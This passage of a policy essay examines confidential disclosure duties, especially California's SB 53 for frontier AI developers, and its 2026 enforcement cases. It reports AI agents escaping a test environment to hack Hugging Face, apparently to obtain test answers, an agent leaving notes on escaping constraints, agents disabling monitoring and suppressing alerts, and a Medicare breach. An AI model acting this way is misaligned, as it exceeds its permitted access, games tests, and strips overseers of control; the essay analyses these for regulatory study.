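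The ratings are less encouraging. The agency announced a dramatic rise in compliance after 2006, but it had started counting factories that only nearly complied as compliant. Of the 466 firms it rated in 2004–05, 52% fully complied. In 2008–09, 40% of those Lee could still identify did. The agency said it had become stricter, so the factories may not have become dirtier. But their managers' praise for the programme is weak evidence that they became cleaner. Environmental groups called the programme greenwashing and said companies used good ratings to silence critics.

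Indonesian managers also learned from inspectors, who visited the factories and suggested improvements. Earlier research from Massachusetts, which Lee cites, comes closer to isolating the effect of preparation. The state required circuit-board makers to report plans for using fewer toxic chemicals. While preparing the plans, the firms found it useful to account for where their chemicals went, and they set up systems to track and reduce chemical use. Another study found that such reporting led firms to carry out their plans even without outside pressure. However, planning to use fewer chemicals takes more thought than reporting last year's emissions.

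### Better tax records

Multinationals' country-by-country reports are confidential, so publicity cannot explain any benefit from preparing them. Many companies did not have the figures ready, so their tax staff had to collect them from subsidiaries and other departments. Some companies may have needed new software or more people.

*Does Tax Transparency Improve or Impair Internal Control Quality?* (Münster and Watrin, 2022) tested whether this work improved American companies' internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors out of their accounts. Auditors must report serious weaknesses in these controls. After the reports became mandatory, the chance of a serious tax-related weakness at companies that had to file fell by about 0.6 percentage points relative to multinationals too small to file. That is a large change, since only 1.8% of the smaller companies' audits found such a weakness.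 But the sample contained only about a hundred of these weaknesses, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Controls unrelated to tax did not detectably change.

*When Mandatory Private Disclosure Meets Voluntary Public Disclosure* (2024) found that multinationals became more likely to publish forecasts of their after-tax earnings once they had to file confidential reports. The increase was larger at companies whose internal tax information had improved. Analysts' forecasts of after-tax earnings also became more accurate, so a confidential filing can indirectly help people who never see it.

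But American companies do not seem to have used their better records to behave better. Münster and Watrin cite a study by Nessa and colleagues that used confidential tax data and found no significant change in how much income these companies shifted abroad. Controls improved mostly at companies that had avoided tax aggressively. Münster and Watrin suggest that companies may strengthen their controls to protect their tax strategies from the authorities' objections. Similarly, the coating plant's manager might buy a better meter and use it to defend the current emissions. Effective tax rates did rise at companies from other countries.

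### Compliance for show

American law often reduces a company's liability for misconduct if the company can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, found little evidence that such programmes prevent misconduct and growing evidence that they do not. A court can easily confirm that a company has a code of conduct and a training course but has trouble judging whether they work. Companies can therefore reduce their legal risk with programmes that are largely for show.

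The sociologist Lauren Edelman made a similar argument about employment law. Companies adopted anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, and judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked. A British rule requiring large companies to publish their tax strategies also seems to have had a superficial effect. According to research by Bilicka and colleagues, which Münster and Watrin cite, companies wrote more about their strategies but did not change their overall tax behaviour.

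This criticism, too, has less force against a figure that somebody could later check, such as the coating plant's tonnage.

Krawiec also points out that lawyers and compliance staff help settle what vague laws mean in practice, and have a stake in the answer. Both groups are prominent among Lytton and Tucker's interviewees. Lawyers become more important when a duty makes a fund consult them, so they have reason to think well of that duty.

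### What 20 interviewees can show

Lytton and Tucker began their interviews by asking who drafts, reviews and signs off on the documents, and what happens when a fund drifts from its stated strategy, rather than by presenting their thesis. The interviewees' decades of experience make them good witnesses to these practices. Their accounts are decent evidence that lawyers sometimes use a prospectus to restrain a manager, and that preparing one can be more than paperwork.

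Interviews with twenty chosen people cannot show how often this happens, or how funds would behave without the duty. The groups that Lytton and Tucker list also do not include investment managers, whom the lawyers say they restrain. Managers may have considered a meeting an obstacle even if the lawyer remembers it as teamwork. In a study of safety practices inside organisations, Silbey and a colleague found that staff saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending partly on their own expertise and authority.

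The interviewees had worked at funds that hold more than a quarter of the $34 trillion American market, so their accounts may not apply to a small fund with few lawyers. One of the researchers, Lytton, already favoured disclosure and had defended it in *There is More to Mandatory Disclosure than Meets the Eye* (2014).

The most important limit in applying this evidence to confidential filings is that all these funds publish their prospectuses and can face action by the SEC or their own shareholders. No outsider is involved when a lawyer tells a manager to sell the risky bonds, but the manager listens partly because one might read the prospectus later. If the filing were confidential, the lawyer could still warn the manager about the SEC, but shareholders would be a much less convincing threat.

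## The first year of disclosure laws for frontier AI developers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Unlike a mutual fund's prospectus, which anyone can download, the disclosures that the law requires from AI companies are only partly public. The rest go to a state emergency office.

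The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

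### What California makes public and what it keeps confidential

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. The company largely writes its own rules, but the law then requires it to follow them.

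A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

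A release here means making the model available to third parties, so a company can use a model internally for months without publishing a transparency report about it. Two confidential filings to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services partly fill that gap. One reports any "critical safety incident", and the other, the internal-use summary, covers the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

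| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the model's release | Anyone |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The emergency office, and officials who receive a copy |
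| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Emergency office staff with a "specific need to know" |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries, the two confidential filings, are exempt from California's public-records law. The legislature said they could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The emergency office and the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The disclosure law does not mention sharing internal-use summaries.

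Under the law, the office "shall review" the incident reports that developers send, but it has no such duty for the internal-use summaries. The law also doesn't list what a summary must contain, although it does for transparency reports. Staff may well read every summary, but of the four documents, it is the one that could most easily go unread.

From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees who work on these risks, whom the law protects from retaliation. Neither report has to cover internal-use summaries.

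### False statements and the million-dollar cap

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban covers unpublished statements too, so a false summary of the risks from using a model internally could violate it.

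An exception covers statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, so it does not protect a sincere but careless statement. But developers have no meter for a model's risk like the one at the coating plant, so a developer that wrongly called the risk "low" can often argue that its judgement was reasonable at the time.

A large developer that files nothing, makes misleading statements, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large, although several violations could add up. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a campaign group that spots a violation of SB 53 can only complain to the state and the press. The Sierra Club, by contrast, could sue Union Oil over the refinery's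 own reports.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

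New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. She also promised an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union relies more on confidential filings than California, where developers publish their main document about a new model on a website. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply. Developers that sign it send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these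 models, around the time they release a model. The report describes the model, its risks and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for releasing it. Under the code, they publish a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law has a much narrower provision, which does not count signing the European code but allows the emergency office to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter.

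### February 2026: a watchdog compares two documents

The first prominent accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect, and it relied on public documents. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk it rated "high". Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published safety framework with its published report on the model. The group said the framework required extra safeguards at that risk level, to prevent behavior such as a model deceiving its developer, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

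OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and its tests suggested that this one did not. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project answered that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

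The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The dispute resembles the case of a mutual fund manager who buys bonds that the prospectus does not allow. OpenAI could have made its documents agree by adding safeguards or rewriting the framework, and SB 53 permits a rewrite if the company publishes it with a justification. A watchdog can find a mismatch between two documents quickly and at little expense, but it cannot tell from them whether the model was dangerous or whether the missing safeguards would have helped.

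### July 2026: an agent breaks into Hugging Face

The second episode was much more serious, and the early facts about it did not come from a mandated disclosure. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The test environment should have been sealed off from the internet, but it wasn't. Agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

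Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI announced it on 21 July, calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Three days later Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had not noticed it for about a week.

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter, released by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), says that it relies on public reporting. It cites Reuters, the BBC, the technology site Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face's account of the attack and OpenAI's own announcement, but no regulatory filing.

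Reuters reported that in an earlier case an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. People familiar with the company's practices said employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of test data. If these accounts are right, OpenAI had warning signs that an internal-use summary ought to discuss.

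The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and to protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop tests of this kind until it showed that it could run them safely. They wrote that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which are much older than any law on frontier AI.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California took the view that the intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definitions show how that could be. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

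1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

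Nobody is known to have been hurt, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closer to applying, because the agents did get around OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an escape. But it isn't clear that exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer. The developer makes the first judgement on this, before the state has seen anything.

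A model evaded control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is almost exactly what the law describes as a catastrophic risk. But the law requires far more harm before a developer has to report such an event.

Calls to change the law came quickly, including from OpenAI, which had originally opposed it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 22 August Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that the company wanted the state to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argued that Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. In November Ziosi wrote that California still had to ensure, among other fixes, that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

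SB 53's built-in review would not close this gap because it does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

### The subpoena and the lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Reports of a widening federal inquiry into OpenAI and other developers had surfaced the day before, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

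On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape for weeks before the attack and broke its internal policies. If those policies are part of OpenAI's published safety framework, breaking them could also violate SB 53. The complaint's title page, however, cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

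In its complaint, California says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Department of Justice also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

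These are one side's allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. OpenAI's 27 disclosures may also be more than its competitors have made, so the gap between 27 and 80 doesn't show that it is the least open of them.

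The admission suggests that the state did not learn the full number from SB 53 filings. Most of the 80 incidents probably fell below the reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face intrusion did. The emergency office may have held reports on a few of them, and the attorney general may have needed fuller evidence for court.

Bonta is seeking penalties under the unfair-competition law of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single serious breach. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. But the fines probably matter less to OpenAI than the court orders Bonta wants, which would force the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

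One later event looks more like a critical safety incident. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If an agent did so by deceiving the company, and the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to tell the emergency office within 15 days of discovery, but the public can't check whether it did.

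### The Australian Medicare portal

The complaint mentions attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, apparently a reference to Australia. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

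The delay has at least two possible explanations. OpenAI may have known for months and said nothing, or it may have discovered the breach only when it reviewed its records after July. The complaint gives some support to the second, since it says OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks since the Hugging Face one. Late discovery would be less dishonest but still worrying, because a company cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time.

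Even a prompt report to California might not have helped Australia, because SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the victim of an attack. The 24-hour rule can require reports to bodies other than the emergency office, but only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and a breach with minor direct effects would not pose one. The law lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments.

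### Who receives the filings

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* is a short web page that links to a secure portal. Developers use the portal to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the public can also report incidents there. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for information about cyber threats. Its staff are well suited to read a report about an AI agent that hacked a company, but judging whether a developer has properly assessed the risk from a model that nobody outside it has used takes different skills.

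The office shows some sign of acquiring them. One of the writers of *Trust but Verify*, formerly at the University of Oxford, now works there. But one hire is little evidence of how large the team is or whether anyone has time to question a summary.

Expertise is also likely to be scarce, according to the report. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, but it relies on government bodies to verify their claims. Ziosi says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" for this to work. In 1933, few officials read registration statements, but those who did could at least recognize a bad balance sheet.

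Because the filings are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's internal-use summaries mentioned the weaknesses in its test environment before July. If a summary called the environment secure, the attorney general might have a false-statement case, subject to the good-faith exception. If it described the problem accurately, officials had a warning months before the attack. Outsiders also cannot compare different companies' summaries the way the Center for Auto Safety compared Honda's totals with those of its rivals.

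The exemption from the public-records law covers the reports themselves but, on its face, not how many reports arrived, how many people handle them, or how often staff write back with questions. Publishing those numbers would reveal a good deal about whether anyone reads the reports, while disclosing little about any model.

The yearly report due from January 2027 will be incomplete. It only has to cover critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so by the state's own reading of the law, it can leave out the Hugging Face intrusion.

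## What confidentiality removes from AI disclosures

Nobody outside California's emergency office can tell whether its staff read the internal-use summaries. If they don't, does having to file one still restrain a developer? A short argument suggests that it mostly doesn't:

1. When an agency does not read a filing, discipline has to come from outside readers, later liability or the internal effect.
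2. Confidentiality removes the outside readers.
3. Later liability often starts with a tip from an outside reader, so confidentiality weakens it too.
4. The internal effect depends on people in the company believing that somebody may check.

If all of this is true, confidential filings lose most of their force unless the agency reads them.

### How well the premises hold up

The list of routes leaves out firms' expectation that regulators will use what they file. Multinationals seem to have shifted less profit because they expected tax authorities to use their confidential reports. A developer may likewise behave better because it expects the emergency office to read its summaries, whether or not the office does. But each unanswered filing weakens that expectation, and a developer that files every three months accumulates them four times as fast as the coating plant, which files once a year.

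AI has more attentive outside readers than most industries, and confidentiality removes nearly all of them. A Boeing plant's misleading chromium figures sat in a public register for years, whereas the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. The law restricts who may see a summary held by the emergency office, but it does not stop a company from showing its own summary to an evaluator or publishing it.

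The claim about tips is the weakest of the four. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion because it was the victim, and employees reveal more frauds at large American companies than the media do. Someone who has suffered visible harm does not need a filing to sue. But an internal-use summary mostly covers harm that hasn't happened yet. If a model switches off its monitoring and an engineer catches it an hour later, there is no victim to complain. The claim is much stronger for near misses like that, because only an employee, an evaluator or an official is likely to report them.

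One of the two parts of the internal effect doesn't need an audience, because a company can learn something by preparing a filing, as Massachusetts circuit-board makers did when they had to account for their chemicals. An internal-use summary offers little of this learning. SB 53 calls for a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the company learns from the assessment, before it starts the summary. A company that made no assessment would seem to have nothing to file, although it might then be breaking its own published framework, which has to cover these risks.

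The other part is the leverage that a filing gives the people who prepare it. A fund's lawyer can tell a manager to sell risky bonds because the SEC or a shareholder might compare them with the prospectus. A safety researcher at a developer could similarly object to running a model unsupervised because the company would have to admit it to the state. This objection works only if colleagues think the state would notice. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Vinten and colleagues which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. The tax evidence is consistent with this, since companies raised their tax rates much more when authorities in many countries would receive the report.

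| Route | Does it need public text? | What remains for an internal-use summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside readers | Yes | Nothing, unless the company shares the summary |
| Attorney general's lawsuit | No | The power to demand documents, once there is a reason to look |
| Victims' lawsuit | No | Use as evidence under older laws, if a court allows access |
| Employees who report concerns | No | Legal protection, but only some employees will know what the summary says |
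| Agency returns to its own files | No | Possible, if something else draws attention to the company |
| Learning from preparation | No | Little, because the assessment comes first |
| Leverage inside the company | No, but it needs a possible checker | As much as people believe the office reads |

### Who can obtain a summary after an accident

Suppose a model that a company uses internally helps cause a serious accident in 2028, after a 2026 summary called the risk low. The attorney general could demand the company's copy of the summary, as Bonta did with other OpenAI documents in his September subpoena. Getting the emergency office's copy should be easy too. SB 53's rules on sharing reports don't cover the summaries, but a state lawyer investigating a false summary presumably has a "specific need to know" what is in it.

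The victims could not sue under SB 53, but the duties it imposes do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". They could therefore sue for negligence, for example, and use the summary to show what the company knew and when.

The exemption from the public-records law stops a journalist from obtaining the summary through a records request, but parties to a lawsuit can demand relevant evidence under separate rules. The emergency office might still refuse, because California's Evidence Code lets a public agency withhold information it received in confidence if a statute forbids disclosure or if the need for secrecy outweighs the need for the evidence. A court would have to decide whether SB 53's need-to-know rule counts as forbidding disclosure.

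The victims would probably do better to request documents from the company in their lawsuit, since it holds the full assessment behind the summary. Robert Bilott got DuPont's internal documents this way. A judge might let the victims' lawyers read the assessment if they keep any trade secrets confidential, so it could help win the lawsuit without reaching the press. The company must also still have the documents when the victims ask for them. SB 53's five-year retention rule does not cover internal-use summaries, and DuPont's blood-test results took 20 years to reach the EPA.

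The penalty for a false summary is small. If admitting a problem would delay a project and cost the company $20 million (a figure invented for illustration), then by Becker's condition a $1 million penalty would not deter it from lying, even if exposure were certain. Damages in a victims' lawsuit could be far larger, so the summary may matter more as evidence in that lawsuit than as an offence in itself. SB 53 also doesn't require a named person to certify the summary, whereas an employee had to certify Union Oil's discharge reports under penalty of law.

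### What employees can do

Employees are the most likely to know that a summary is false. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected from retaliation for reporting a violation of the law to the authorities, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation. A narrower group, those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a serious danger that breaks no law. An employee in this group can sue if the company punishes them for reporting. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

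These protections have gaps. The law does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, whom companies often use for safety testing. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater threat. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it adds no protection for telling a journalist. LawAI also doubts that a report would achieve much, because the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken a law.

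Late amendments narrowed the protections. A defender of the amendments told the San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, and that the developers worried about their trade secrets.

SB 53 does not require a company to show its internal-use summary to its staff, so a researcher who knows that a model disabled its monitoring may not know that the company told the state something else. LawAI points out that companies have some incentive to tell employees which incidents they have reported, so that employees don't report them again. Sharing the summaries with employees would also help, because a false one would be much harder to hide if everyone who worked on the assessment could read it.

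### The case for confidentiality

Companies may say more in private than in public. In *Finding a Better Disinfectant*, Plume (2021) argues that regulators should rely less on public disclosure and more on confidential supervision, as bank regulators have long done. Plume compares this to talking privately with a lawyer or a priest, to whom people admit things they would never say to a crowd. Companies can also prepare a public report months ahead and tidy up their affairs for it, which is harder when a supervisor may ask a question at any time.

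Confidentiality makes confessing less damaging to a firm, because customers, reporters and claimants' lawyers don't learn about the problem. But if nobody reads the filings, they do nothing to increase the chance that a lying firm is caught, and Kaplow and Shavell's model of confession also depends on that chance.

There is some direct evidence about AI companies. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". This is a single voluntary report and the two versions are not far apart, but the company was franker about its doubts in the version that the public could not read. Outsiders learned of the difference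 only because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read the confidential version and pointed it out.

Publication can also do harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that describing a company's safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around them. Details of computing use might reveal a new model to rivals months before its release. If rivals learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research, they might feel they had to do the same, which would speed up the race that safety rules are meant to slow.

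These are good reasons to keep some details secret, but weaker reasons to keep the whole summary secret. Lawmakers could have made companies publish the summaries with redactions, as SB 53 allows for its public documents. They seem to have considered something similar for a while. A California Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 notes that recent amendments had removed risk assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

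### Bank examiners read what they receive

Supporters of confidentiality can point to banking, where supervision has worked largely in secret since the 1860s, but Plume's account shows that examiners had much more than the banks' own reports. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which Congress created during the Civil War, sent examiners to every national bank without warning at least twice a year. They could enter any room and open any drawer, and in extreme cases the office could revoke a bank's charter. California's emergency office receives a document from a developer, but SB 53 gives the office no power to go and check it.

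One traditional reason for secrecy in banking does not apply to AI developers either. Regulators feared that bad news about a bank would scare depositors into withdrawing their money, which could ruin a bank that might otherwise have recovered. AI developers could lose customers and investors, but they face nothing quite like a bank run.

Plume makes a legal argument for supervision but does not measure how well it works. Bank failures remained common in the late nineteenth century, partly because banks that disliked federal rules could often get a state charter instead. Examiners can also read the right documents and still fail. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had found weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

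Government testers have already done something similar with AI on a small scale. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards, even though the public could not see what was tested. But the companies had chosen to cooperate, so this is poor evidence about a company with something to hide.

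### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Before SB 53 passed, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named three key instruments for making AI companies more transparent: whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, and public information. For internal-use summaries, the law provides only whistleblower protection. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began to supply some of the third-party evaluation.

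One proposal is to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies, as bank examiners do in banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

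The terms differ a good deal, as Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe them:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited by agreed rules, but covers training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
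| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions | Public reports, including on the limits of the work | Released models only; OpenAI can request redactions |

Anthropic's terms are a clear improvement on recent practice. In June, METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic made no redactions.

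METR's November report on Anthropic shows how confidentiality limits what an embedded evaluator can publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data over eleven weeks. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It published its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public therefore has an informed opinion but must trust METR for much of the reasoning. The public still learns far more from this report than from an internal-use summary.

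The Transluce agreement has a more serious limitation for this question, because Transluce's staff may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though they can examine at least one. Those are the models an internal-use summary is meant to cover. Transluce's complete findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. So the pilot may strengthen the internal effect, because OpenAI's staff know that somebody is checking and will tell the directors, while adding little for outside readers.

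Critics think the programmes promise too much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but says the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Safety researchers told NPR much the same. In September, before Anthropic had published its terms, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with bank supervisors because a bank cannot tell its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges also cited METR's statement that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies.

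The objection about authority seems right to me. An evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill may still find problems. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, according to Charnock and colleagues. But a company in serious trouble would have the strongest reason to end the evaluator's access, and evaluators who report a company to the state lack the protection that SB 53 gives employees. A law that guaranteed access would fix the first problem, and extending SB 53's whistleblower protection to evaluators would fix the second.

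Evaluators could also read the filings. A METR employee, for example, could compare Anthropic's summary with what the company's systems do and tell the emergency office whether the summary was accurate, without publishing any of it. This arrangement does not appear in any of the published terms.

### Cheaper substitutes

A public list of filings would be the easiest addition. It could give the date of each summary, the company that sent it and whether the office replied with questions. The list could not show whether a summary was true, but it would expose a company that had quietly moved from quarterly summaries to yearly ones. It would also restore a small part of the scrutiny that outside readers provide, since a missing or late filing can be revealing by itself, as the late reports of stock options were.

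Anonymised summaries, like the yearly report on incidents, would help lawmakers more than they would restrain any one company. National totals from the Toxics Release Inventory added to the pressure for tougher air-pollution law, so combined figures on how often internal models evade monitoring might do something similar. But anonymity is hard to preserve in such a small industry. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only one company, OpenAI, that was publicly known to meet SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer. Unless the office wrote very vaguely, readers could guess which company a summary described.

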